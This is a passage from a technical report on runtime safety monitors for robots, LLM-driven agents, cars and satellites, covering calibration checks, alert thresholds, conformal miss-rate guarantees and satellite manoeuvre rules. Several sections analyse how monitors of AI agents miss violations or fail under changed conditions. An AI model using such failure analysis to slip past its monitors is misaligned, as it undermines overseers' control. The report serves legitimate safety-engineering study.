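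The result can also depend on how the tester groups the estimates. In their 2025 work on racing cars, Mao and colleagues put the same number of estimates in each group to avoid nearly empty groups. But with ten groups of 100, the top group in the example would combine all 50 of the 70% runs with 50 of the 30% runs. The average estimate would be 50% and about 50 of the 100 runs would end in a violation, so the two errors would cancel out. Dimitriadis and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the groups instead of picking them by hand. It goes through the estimates in order and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the estimate rises.

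No way of grouping the estimates helps if they aren't independent. A monitor that updates ten times a second produces 600 estimates a minute, but they mostly describe the same situation and have the same outcome. The number of separate runs is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of estimates.

Papers on monitors also use "calibrate" in another sense. Liu and colleagues calibrate ReAP's alarm thresholds on successful runs, choosing levels that few of those runs cross at each stage of the task. This controls false alarms, but the procedure uses no failed runs, so it can't show how many runs with a score of 0.3 go on to fail.

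### Why rare violations defeat the direct check

A clean record doesn't mean the risk is zero. If each run has a violation probability of p, the chance of n clean runs is again (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 reminder for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

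Thirty runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation probability of about 10%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, or about 47,000 runs if one has a violation. All of these runs must meet the conditions of the claim. If a monitor shows 1 in 10,000 only when the robot is in the kitchen, runs in the hallway don't count as evidence for that estimate.

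High estimates are also hard to check when violations are rare. For the robot that breaks its rule on one trip in fifty, a calibrated monitor can show 30% or more on at most one trip in fifteen. If it did so more often, those trips alone would produce more violations than the robot has. Collecting 100 trips with such high estimates would therefore take at least 1,500 trips in total.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative figures such as the upper bound can backfire when they enter later calculations. They recommend combining the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk. If the display showed only the upper bound, to be on the safe side, a new robot with 30 clean runs would show a risk of 10%, even if a thousand similar robots had almost never failed. A monitor with a threshold just below 10% would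 then raise an alert on every run.

Researchers can use simulation to check a monitor without waiting for violations. Skurka and colleagues know the true transition probabilities of their simulated systems, so they can calculate the probability an ideal monitor would show. They compare their monitor's estimates with the ideal ones on up to 500 test sequences per system, which reveals an underestimate even if no violation follows. The comparison does not test whether the simulator represents the real risk accurately.

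### A check that needs only alert records

Many evaluations report how often a monitor raised an alert but not the risk estimates that triggered the alerts. A reliability diagram requires those estimates, but the reported records can still show that a monitor overstates the risk.

Suppose that the estimate is calibrated, the monitor raises an alert when it reaches t, and a share f of all runs ends in a violation. Let v be the share of runs that get an alert and end in a violation, and s the share that get an alert and stay safe. At the first alert the estimate is at least t, so at least a share t of the runs with alerts must end in a violation:

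v ≥ t(v + s), and therefore s ≤ v(1 − t)/t

Since v can't be larger than f, and safe runs make up 1 − f of the total,

share of safe runs ever flagged ≤ ((1 − t)/t) × f/(1 − f)

With a threshold of 30% and violations in 5% of runs, at most 12% of safe runs can have an alert. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 end in a violation, so at most 50 alerts can be correct. If at least 30% of alerts are correct, at most 167 runs can have alerts. In that case, 117 of them are safe, which is 12% of the 950 safe runs.

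The argument requires the estimate to be calibrated at the moment of the first alert, which is when the operator reads it. An estimate that is right on average over all moments can still be too high at that moment if brief upward errors set off many of the alerts. The check also detects only overstated risk. A monitor that flags more safe runs than the limit allows is overstating the risk, but one that never raises an alert passes, however dangerous the system is.

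This check applies to the false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues measured in ProbGuard's driving tests. The table shows how common violations would have to be for a calibrated monitor to produce these rates. The calculation is original to this report.

| Alert threshold | Safe runs flagged | Limit if 5% of runs end in violation | Smallest share of violating runs that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
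| 70% | 0% | 2% | no minimum |
| 50% | 75% | 5% | 43% |
| 30% | 100% | 12% | 30% |

All three rates fit a calibrated estimate only if at least about 43% of runs end in a violation. Stress tests could have a violation rate that high, but these tests have no natural rate to compare with the 43%, because Wang and colleagues collected violating and safe runs separately. They took the violating scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations, and the safe runs from six other scenarios that included lane changes and pedestrian crossings. On roads where 5% of drives end in a violation, a monitor with these false-alarm rates would be badly miscalibrated.

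Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. But strict thresholds can explain false alarms only up to the limit. Another likely cause is that ProbGuard learned its probabilities from scenarios chosen because they lead to violations. If 43% of drives in those scenarios ended in a violation, compared with 5% of ordinary drives, and the monitor's readings were otherwise equally informative in both, an estimate of 50% would correspond to a risk of about 6.5% in ordinary driving.

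The paper does not establish that its estimates are "well-calibrated". Its only appendix is a proof about how much data the method needs, which doesn't support that claim. The paper also doesn't give the number of safe runs, so the 75% could be based on very few. Publishing each run's highest estimate and its outcome would allow a much better check.

### What breaks calibration in use

The simplest cause of a mismatch between the stated probability and what happens is too little data, as with ProbGuard's 30 runs per scenario. Missing information doesn't always raise the estimate. For satellites, the calculated collision probability can fall as tracking gets worse.

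A monitor with plenty of data can still give inaccurate probabilities when conditions change. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used normal laps by a small camera-driven car to train a predictor that estimates the chance that the car will be within the track limits at a given later frame. They then tested it in the dark, with blurred images, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays. The average calibration error was 27 percentage points, and more than 36 in the dark.

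A standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, an estimate of 2% becomes 12.5% and one of 98% becomes 87.5%. A constant fitted to normal laps reduced the error in the changed conditions only to 22 points. Mao and colleagues increased the constant as the camera images became less familiar and averaged the predictions over slightly altered copies of each image, which reduced the error to 12 points. Their separate score for steering and timing faults added almost nothing, because a car with faulty steering soon ends up in places where the images look unfamiliar anyway.

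This is an improvement, but an average error of 12 points is still large for an operator trying to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% one, and the error on normal laps was about the same. The correction also cannot add information that the predictor lacks. In the dark, at 50 frames ahead, the predictor ranked a safe moment as safer than an unsafe one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving such estimates towards 50% makes them less overconfident but doesn't make it clearer which moments are dangerous.

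Very small probabilities are hard to estimate when they depend on human behaviour. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) note that a car with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a safety violation every ten seconds would have one about every three hours. They argue that safety-critical systems need a risk below 1 in 100 million. They used drone recordings of German motorways to test whether learned models could support such a claim. They made the task unrealistically easy by telling the models each driver's target lane and testing them only on situations like those in the training data.

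Models that assumed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread of trajectories gave reasonable estimates for probabilities down to about 1 in 100. Below that they were highly inaccurate, because drivers occasionally swerve in ways that would be almost impossible under a bell curve. A method that assumed no particular shape avoided this error but needed far more data. Accurately estimating a probability ten times smaller took about ten times as much data. If that trend continues, estimating a probability of 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

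The models in that study are old, but even with better predictors, a one-in-a-million event takes about a million examples to observe once. Importance sampling, which Skurka and colleagues discuss as a way to learn about rare events, reduces that number in simulation. The simulator produces the events more often by a known factor, and the calculation corrects for that factor. This takes far fewer runs, but the estimate still depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing some of the probabilities with rules that road users must obey, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up. The guarantee would then not cover cases where someone breaks those rules.

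The limit matters less for an operator's alert than for a proof of safety, because a monitor with a 10% threshold only has to be accurate around 10%, where even the Gaussian models did reasonably well. It becomes a problem when a display shows "0.0001%" and the operator takes it literally.

### Intervals, assumption monitors and continuous tests

Skurka and colleagues derive their intervals from uncertain transition probabilities, but a designer can also base an interval on the monitor's past errors. Mao and colleagues (2025) group past estimates and repeatedly draw random samples from each group. For every sample, they measure the gap between the average estimate and the observed frequency. They then set the margin to a gap that, say, 95% of the samples don't exceed. If the margin is 5 points, the display can show 14% as "9% to 19%".

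That interval describes the average error among runs with similar estimates, so a particular run's risk may fall well outside it. Each group's margin comes from old data and stays fixed, so the interval changes width only if the estimate moves into another group. Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen when the car encounters something unfamiliar, but a confident wrong estimate would keep its narrow interval.

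Assumption monitoring addresses changed conditions more directly. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Its designers can prove before launch that it won't hit an obstacle or lose the pipeline, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its sonar is accurate to within a known error. A strong current or murky water can break these assumptions. The monitor estimates the probability that they still hold. If that probability is 95%, the probability of a violation is at most 5%, because the proof rules out a violation whenever the assumptions are true.

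The bound is often loose, since a broken assumption doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. Ruchkin and colleagues tighten it by ignoring assumptions that don't currently matter. For example, when the vehicle hasn't detected an obstacle, the accuracy of its obstacle distance measurement is irrelevant. Combining the probabilities of the remaining assumptions requires care, because murky water, for example, can break several at once. If four assumptions each hold with 95% probability, the chance that all four hold is 81% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 80% to 95% if they aren't. The paper outlines this plan but doesn't test it. The plan's main attraction for an operator is that the monitor can identify which assumption is in doubt.

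A designer can also keep testing calibration after the system enters service. But Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) explain in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that classical tests are valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period in advance. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every run and stops at the first significant result will reject a well-calibrated monitor far more than 5% of the time. Arnold and colleagues instead use e-values, which remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

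An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets against the monitor's stated probability. Suppose the monitor shows a 10% risk before every run and an auditor suspects that the true figure is 20%. The auditor starts with one unit, doubles the total after each violation (0.2/0.1), and multiplies it by 8/9 after each safe run (0.8/0.9). If 10% is correct, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If 20% is correct, the auditor typically reaches 20 units after about 70 runs. Rare violations are harder to check, because telling a true risk of 2 in 10,000 from a stated 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 80,000 runs.

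*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends plotting the e-value over time. A rising curve marks a period of miscalibration worth investigating, though it doesn't show the kind of error.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, published in October 2026 by Zhipeng Cao and colleagues, applies the same idea within a single run. A barrier certificate gives each state a danger score, and the safety proof requires that the score doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor tests that requirement by betting against it. The limit on false alarms was set at 5% per run. When the certificates were valid, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting point, and when they were invalid, it exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting points.

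In tests with injected faults, a robot arm left the safe region in 83 of 180 runs without the monitor, and in 19 runs when the monitor's alarms were set to stop the arm. For this test, Cao and colleagues used a setting that raises alarms earlier but loosens the guaranteed false-alarm limit from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

An alarm means that the safety proof no longer fits the data, which doesn't necessarily mean that a violation is likely. In one simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none of them left the safe region. An operator who read those alarms as predictions of violations would conclude that the monitor was useless. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. At 5% per run, a hundred runs could produce five false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of any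 false alarm in those hundred runs below 5% would require a limit of 0.05% per run, and the monitor would then take longer to detect real problems.

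## Setting the threshold

A calibrated estimate gives an operator the probability of a violation, but it doesn't determine whether a 2% risk justifies interrupting a phone call. That depends on how bad the violation would be, what downsides intervening has, and how often intervening works.

### The cost rule

Let p be the violation probability, L the loss from a violation, C the cost of intervening, and r the share of violations that intervening averts. If the operator does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If the operator intervenes, it is C + p(1 − r)L, because intervening costs C even when no violation was coming, and a share 1 − r of violations happen anyway. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

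p × r × L > C

and the threshold is C/(rL). Suppose a violation costs $10,000, and an intervention costs $50 and averts 80% of violations. The threshold is then 50/(0.8 × 10,000), or 0.625%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.625% |
| Intervening costs $500 | 6.25% |
| A violation costs $100,000 | 0.0625% |
| Intervening averts 20% of violations | 2.5% |
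| Intervening averts 0.4% of violations | above 100%, so never intervene |

Medical researchers use the same rule in a different form. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In the robot example, a needless intervention wastes $50 and a missed chance to intervene forgoes $8,000 − $50 = $7,950. The ratio of these amounts is 1 to 159, which as odds corresponds to the same 0.625% threshold.

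A threshold reflects an implicit assumption about how bad a missed violation is compared with a needless intervention. ProbGuard's 10% threshold for the household robot implies that a miss is nine times as bad. The 70% threshold that Wang and colleagues recommend for driving implies that a needless intervention is more than twice as bad as a miss, which few people would say about a collision. They chose 70% because it produced no false alarms, and it may still be reasonable if the estimates are too high or if the response is itself dangerous, like emergency braking on a motorway.

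A monitor also has to do better than always intervening or never intervening, since neither policy needs a monitor. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a prostate cancer model that did worse than performing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk. The invented monitor from the calibration example, which shows 2%, 10%, 30% or 70%, would fail this test at a threshold of 0.625% because it would raise an alert on all 1,000 runs, just as a policy of always intervening would. At a threshold of 20%, it would flag 200 runs, and 90 of them would end in a violation. If each of the 110 false alarms counts a quarter as much as a violation caught, the net benefit is 90 − 110/4, or 62.5. Always intervening would score 132 − 868/4, or −85, and never intervening would score 0.

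A very low threshold is also hard to check. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below 0.625% takes about 480 runs without a violation.

Different people should supply the three inputs. Engineers can measure r in trials. Operators know best how bad an interruption is for them. The loss L should come from the people who would suffer the violation or be held responsible for it, such as the robot's owner, an insurer or a regulator. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. Households with and without small children can differ in the same way. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* recommends basing interventions on an economic evaluation and asking the people affected what they would accept. If a software team sets the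 threshold alone, it makes these judgements for everyone else, usually without writing them down.

The value of r also depends on how much time is left. In the left-turn scenario, ProbGuard's 70% threshold gave a third of a second of warning. A human driver can't take over that fast, so r is close to zero and an alert is useless however high the risk. The 30% threshold gave almost 24 seconds. Lowering the threshold can therefore make each intervention more effective, and r measured at one threshold may not hold at another.

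The rule compares intervening now with never intervening, but an operator can often wait. If the robot has eight minutes left to get back to the stove and calling it takes one minute, the operator loses little by waiting to see whether it returns by itself. The system can then delay the alert, as long as the operator gets it while a call would still work.

### False alarms and attention

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 ends in a violation, and a detector catches 95% of violations and flags 2% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 violations, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe cases. Of its 2,093 alerts, 95 are correct, which is a precision of 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alerts are false.

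Under the cost rule, the operator should still respond to every alert, because a response costs $50 and averts an expected loss of about $360 (0.045 × 0.8 × $10,000, using the earlier figures). But people respond less to alarms that are usually false, so the detector's value depends on how many alerts operators ignore.

A second invented detector, with a higher threshold, catches only 70 of the 100 violations but flags just 100 safe cases, for a precision of 41%. If the operator responds to every alert, the first detector saves about $655,000 after the cost of responding and the second about $552,000. If the operator ignores more than about 16% of the first detector's alerts at random but still responds to all of the second's, the second saves more. A designer who knows L, C and r but has never measured how operators respond therefore can't tell which threshold is better.

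One solution is to let the system take a cheap action by itself at a low threshold and alert a person only at a higher one. Suppose the robot can turn the burner down at a cost of $1 in delay, and that this prevents half of all violations. The threshold for that action is $1/(0.5 × $10,000), or 0.02%. Because the action halves the risk, the operator's threshold, measured on the original estimate, doubles from 0.625% to 1.25%.

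Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, tested an automatic response, with no human monitoring, on a simulated drone whose planning software didn't know where the obstacles were. When the planned path entered a region that resembled earlier crashes, a backup controller steered the drone towards a path it had flown safely before. Collisions fell from 52% of flights to 14%.

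Alerts can also go through a second check before they reach the operator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) suggests passing an alarm to a stronger verifier or a human reviewer. If a second check confirmed 90% of the real alerts in the example and 5% of the false ones, the operator would see about 185 alerts instead of 2,093, and 46% of them would be real, but nine or ten more violations would be missed. This calculation assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is optimistic if both rely on the same camera.

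Several alert levels could separate a 1% risk from a 30% one, so that only the second interrupts the operator. The remaining option is a better detector. To reach 50% precision while still catching 95% of violations, the detector in the example would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 safe cases, about 21 times fewer than it does now. Changing the threshold can't achieve this, because reducing false alarms that way increases misses. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies to AI agents a classical statistical result that, for given information, each miss rate has a minimum false-alarm rate, which no combination of detectors using the same information can beat. A detector already at that minimum needs new information to improve, such as data from another sensor.

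### Trade-offs measured in ProbGuard

The driving tests of Wang and colleagues show how much warning time a lower threshold adds. The averages below cover the seven scenarios with violations, and the false alarms come from separate safe runs.

| Threshold | Average warning | Scenarios with under 1 second | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 7.0 s | 3 of 7 | 0% |
| 50% | 9.2 s | 2 of 7 | 75% |
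| 30% | 18.4 s | 1 of 7 | 100% |

None of the three thresholds would suit a human driver. At 70%, the warning comes too late to use in three scenarios, and at 30%, the monitor raises an alert on every safe run. The averages also hide large differences between scenarios.

When the household robot's estimated risk reached the threshold, Wang and colleagues either stopped the robot or re-prompted its language model with a warning. They measured unsafe behaviour and completed tasks.

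| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

As the stopping threshold falls, more completed tasks are lost for each unsafe run prevented. Lowering it from 50% to 30% prevents 16 unsafe runs in every 100 and loses 21 completed tasks. Lowering it from 30% to 10% prevents fewer than 3 more and loses another 10. Re-prompting at 10% results in fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 50%, so the choice of response matters at least as much as the threshold.

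The best row depends on how many completed tasks a person would give up to prevent one unsafe run. If the figures are taken at face value, having no monitor is best below about 0.4 tasks, re-prompting between 0.4 and 3.1, stopping at 30% between 3.1 and 3.8, and stopping at 10% above 3.8. Someone worried about a kitchen fire would surely give up more than four dinners to prevent one, which implies stopping at 10%. But the robot would then finish only one task in ten, and its owner might well turn the monitor off.

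The table also allows a rough check of the estimates. Compared with no monitor, stopping at 70% reduced unsafe runs by 11.5 percentage points and completed tasks by 10.4. If the stopped runs would otherwise have gone like the unmonitored ones, only about 52% of them were heading for a violation. With a calibrated monitor, at least 70% would have been, which suggests that the high estimates are too high. The evidence is weak, though, because the percentages fit a total of 192 runs, in which case the monitor stopped only about 42.

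### Setting a threshold from recorded violations

People who can't agree on L and C may still agree on how many violations the monitor can miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a general method for choosing a threshold that keeps an average error rate, such as the miss rate, below a chosen limit. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to monitors of language models, using a safety score that falls as danger rises. The steps below use a violation probability, which rises with danger.

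The designer collects n runs that ended in a violation without anyone intervening, and notes the highest estimate the monitor showed in each. For any threshold, let m be the number of these runs in which the estimate never reached it. The designer then picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the permitted miss rate

With 30 recorded violations and a limit of 10%, m can be at most 2, because 3/31 is 9.7% and 4/31 is 12.9%. The threshold is therefore the third-lowest of the 30 peaks. If the next violating run resembles the recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the run only if its peak is in one of the lowest three places.

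The peak risk estimates must come early enough to be useful. If the designer includes estimates up to the moment of the violation, an alert raised at that moment counts as a success. Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling a run as unsafe from a point several steps before the violation.

Even with m at zero, the formula needs at least 19 recorded violations for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the system can keep the guarantee only by raising an alert every time. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) recommends about one and a half times the minimum, or around 30 violations for a 5% limit.

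Ray had 23 AI models judge 97 legitimate instructions to an agent and 35 that broke its rules. He used half of the data at a time to set each model's threshold, which left only 17 or 18 violations. A 5% limit on missed violations requires at least 19, so every model's threshold blocked everything. With a 10% limit, the model he examined most closely missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions.

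The method doesn't need calibrated or even good estimates to keep the miss rate within its limit. Luo and colleagues tested this with a robot gripper by replacing the predicted chance of a successful grasp with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised alerts on 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded. With the real predictions, it raised alerts on 11% of those grasps when the miss-rate limit was 5%, and on 4% when the limit was 10%. In a driving test with 50 to 70 recorded dangerous situations, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

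The 5% limit applies to the share of violations that are missed, not the share of alerts that are false. An operator who hears "at most 5% missed" could easily take it to mean that 95% of alerts are real. If only 1 in 1,000 grasps failed, the gripper's 11% false-alarm rate would mean that fewer than 1% of alerts were real. The limit on misses would still hold, because the method uses only the violations and doesn't depend on how common they are.

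### What the guarantee averages over

The 10% limit is an average over all the sets of 30 violations the designer might have collected, so the true miss rate for any one set may be higher. Setting the threshold at the third-lowest of the 30 peaks leaves about a 41% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%, and a 15% chance that it exceeds 15%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the miss rate below the limit with a chosen confidence. Using the lowest of the 30 peaks gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%, but causes more false alarms. The same confidence for a 5% limit requires 59 recorded violations, compared with 19 for a limit that holds only on average.

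The limit is also an average over conditions. If a sixth of all violations happen in the rain, a monitor that misses 15% of those and 3% of the rest has an overall miss rate of 5%. A driver in a rainy city would face a miss rate well above 5%. Luo and colleagues' goals for future work include a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining. Setting a separate threshold for each condition could provide this, but each threshold would need recorded violations from its own condition.

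Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter a lot to a company with a large fleet. In their driving data, the miss rate varied little between random test sets, which suggests that clustering is limited in ordinary traffic. A faulty software update could still cause misses across the whole fleet at once.

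All of this assumes that future violations resemble the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where their simulated drone started. They set the threshold from 25 recorded collisions, with a 5% limit on misses. When the recordings included collisions in both halves of the room, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if later flights started mostly in one half. When all the recorded collisions came from one half, the miss rate rose steadily as more flights started in the other. If a tenth of future violations are of a new kind and the monitor misses all of them, along with 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%.

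Weighting the recorded cases can help if the designer knows how conditions have changed. For example, a recorded violation in the rain would count double if rain is now twice as common among the violations. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses this approach and warns that large weights may require more data. Weighting can't make up for a kind of violation that the recordings don't contain.

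Acting on the estimate can change which violations occur. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone's planner avoid the suspected danger region at all times, 32% of flights still ended in a collision, mostly near the corners of obstacles. They got the 14% result by leaving the planner alone until an alert and only then switching to the backup, so the drone behaved as it had in the recordings until the alert. Operators who respond to alerts cause a similar problem. The violations that still happen are largely those that the monitor missed or the operators failed to stop, so a designer can't simply add them to the original data and recalculate the threshold.

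### When equal risks call for different actions

A single threshold makes sense only if intervening works about equally well in every state. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that this condition often doesn't hold. Suppose two AI agents each have an 82% chance of failing at their task. One has gone to the wrong room, and a more capable helper could still finish the job. The other has done something irreversible that makes its task impossible to finish. Calling the helper is worthwhile for the first agent but a waste for the second, which should quit. The 82% is correct for both, but a rule based only on risk has to treat them the same way.

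Better calibration doesn't solve this. A correction that lowers 82% to 60% does so for both agents. As long as the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, any threshold on the corrected estimates selects the same states as some threshold on the original ones. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with the agents' own confidence scores. A standard correction reduced the calibration error from 46 percentage points to less than one but didn't change the quality of the resulting decisions.

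An experiment measured how much this worsens outcomes in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as agents. Each recorded run was replayed to a chosen point, and three actions were tried from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulator's built-in expert planner, and quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each step. The regret of a decision rule is the average gap between its score and the score of the best of the three actions.

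They then trained predictors on different targets, keeping the inputs, learning method and procedure for choosing thresholds the same. Regret was 0.513 for the predictor of failure, 0.094 for the predictor of the score after a handover, and 0.069 for the one that predicted both that score and the score after continuing. Predicting failure did worst because a high failure score didn't distinguish states where handing over was best from states where quitting was best. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%.

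Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the helper. A controller that used the failure score handed over 48% of tasks, and the agent or the helper completed 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions handed over 35%, and the agent or the helper completed 45%. When every task was handed over, the helper completed 40%. This comparison is less clean than the first test's because the second controller also used more detailed inputs than a single score. Its average score was 0.020, barely better than the −0.010 for quitting every task at the start, so much of its advantage may come from quitting at the right times.

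The objection is sound, but it applies more to automatic decisions than to alerts. When the failure score was above 0.7, continuing was the best action in only about 6% of states, so the score worked very well as a signal that something needed attention. It wasn't enough to decide between helping and quitting, but a person who looks at the situation might be able to decide. The experiments can't settle this because none used a person as the helper. The first test used an expert planner, and the live one used a stronger model. The failures were also unfinished tasks rather than safety violations. If stopping the robot reliably prevents the violation, as turning off the stove does, it matters less whether anyone can rescue the task.

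The size of the effect also depends on the helper. Training on outcomes reduced regret by 0.396 in the main ALFWorld comparison and by 0.076 in ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of science experiments. On two question-answering tests, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, regret fell by 0.029 and 0.019, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

The cost rule can handle the objection if r describes the current state instead of an average. At a risk of 82% and a loss of $10,000, intervening is worth $6,560 before costs if it works 80% of the time, and nothing if it can't work. The display should therefore show the risk with and without a specific action, for example "14% if you do nothing, 3% if you call the robot back now", along with how long that action will still work. An operator can compare the two risks without knowing r.

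The second number needs its own data and calibration check. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, testing the intervention as well as letting the agent continue roughly doubled data collection time, although in a separate test a quarter of the extra trials gave 92% of the benefit. Trials with human operators are much slower, and an operator who is shown the same moment twice will remember the first time. Until there are data on the intervention, a display that shows only the 14% should also include a note that the effect of intervening is unknown.

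## How satellite operators use a collision probability threshold

Satellite operators have been acting on an explicit violation probability for about 25 years. It is the probability that a satellite will collide with another satellite or a piece of debris during a single close approach, called a conjunction. The usual intervention is a small thruster burn that shifts the satellite's orbit. Some companies let software decide whether to intervene, while other organisations keep analysts on call.

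### From warning to manoeuvre

The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and sends operators a conjunction data message when it predicts that two of them will pass close together. *Collision avoidance*, a guide from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes how its control centre responds. Software takes the satellite's orbit from the centre's latest measurements, and the other object's position and uncertainty from the message. It projects both forward to the time of closest approach and computes the probability of a collision. An analyst then decides whether the satellite should manoeuvre. If so, the team plans the manoeuvre, uploads it, and later returns the satellite to its working orbit.

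The calculation is mostly geometry. The objects pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight, so only their separation in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion matters. The software centres a bell-shaped cloud of possible positions on the estimated miss and adds up the part of the cloud that would mean a collision. If the cloud is circular and much larger than the objects, the result is approximately

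p = (R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

where R is the combined radius of the two objects, S is the standard deviation of the position error, and D is the estimated miss distance.

Because of the deadline, operators must choose between acting early and waiting for better data. Alfano, Oltrogge and Arona (2022) surveyed 20 satellite operators for *Operators' Requirements for SSA Services*. Most of those with satellites in low orbit preferred to manoeuvre about 72 hours before closest approach, but one waited until about six hours before. All the low-orbit operators who gave a reaction time could manoeuvre within 12 hours of a warning.

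### Three thresholds and what they imply

| Operator | Manoeuvres when |
| --- | --- |
| Customary rule | the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
| SpaceX | the probability exceeds 3 in 10 million, with additional rules on miss distance |
| OneWeb, rule 1 | the probability exceeds 2 in 100,000, or the miss distance is under 100 m |
| OneWeb, rule 2 | the probability exceeds 1 in a million, the miss distance is under 2 km and the vertical separation is under 100 m |
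| OneWeb, rule 3 | the vertical separation is under 50 m and the other two components are each under 500 m |

SpaceX's figure comes from its July 2026 report to the US communications regulator describing its practice (SpaceX, 2026). OneWeb's rules come from *Space Traffic Management Performance for Large Constellations*, a paper by engineers at its owner, Eutelsat (Minguijon Pallas, Hervieu and Dominguez-Adame Palomo, 2025). The distance rules are useful because the probability isn't always available. Some operators publish a satellite's planned path without its uncertainty, and for those cases OneWeb worked out a fallback with NASA based on the geometry of the encounter.

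NASA also recommends that a manoeuvre reduce the collision probability by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30, according to Lewis and Skelton in *Safety Considerations for Large Constellations of Satellites*. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) report in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that NASA's conjunction team has used two thresholds, monitoring everything above 1 in 10 million and treating anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* that the customary thresholds evolved over decades with little discussion of error rates.

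Under the cost rule, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre that reliably prevents it. SpaceX's threshold implies a ratio of about 3.3 million. At either threshold, nearly all manoeuvres are unnecessary. Even if the probability is exactly right, an operator who manoeuvres at 1 in 10,000 would have avoided a collision anyway 9,999 times out of 10,000. An operator of household robots would probably switch off a monitor that raised so many false alarms, but satellite operators accept them because a manoeuvre costs little and a collision also leaves debris that endangers other operators' satellites.

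Operators set higher thresholds when changing course is more disruptive. One operator in Alfano and colleagues' survey has satellites without thrusters, which can change course only by turning to increase their drag. This can interrupt the mission for days, and the operator doesn't give a conjunction special attention until the collision probability reaches 1 in 100.

### Why the decision moves to software

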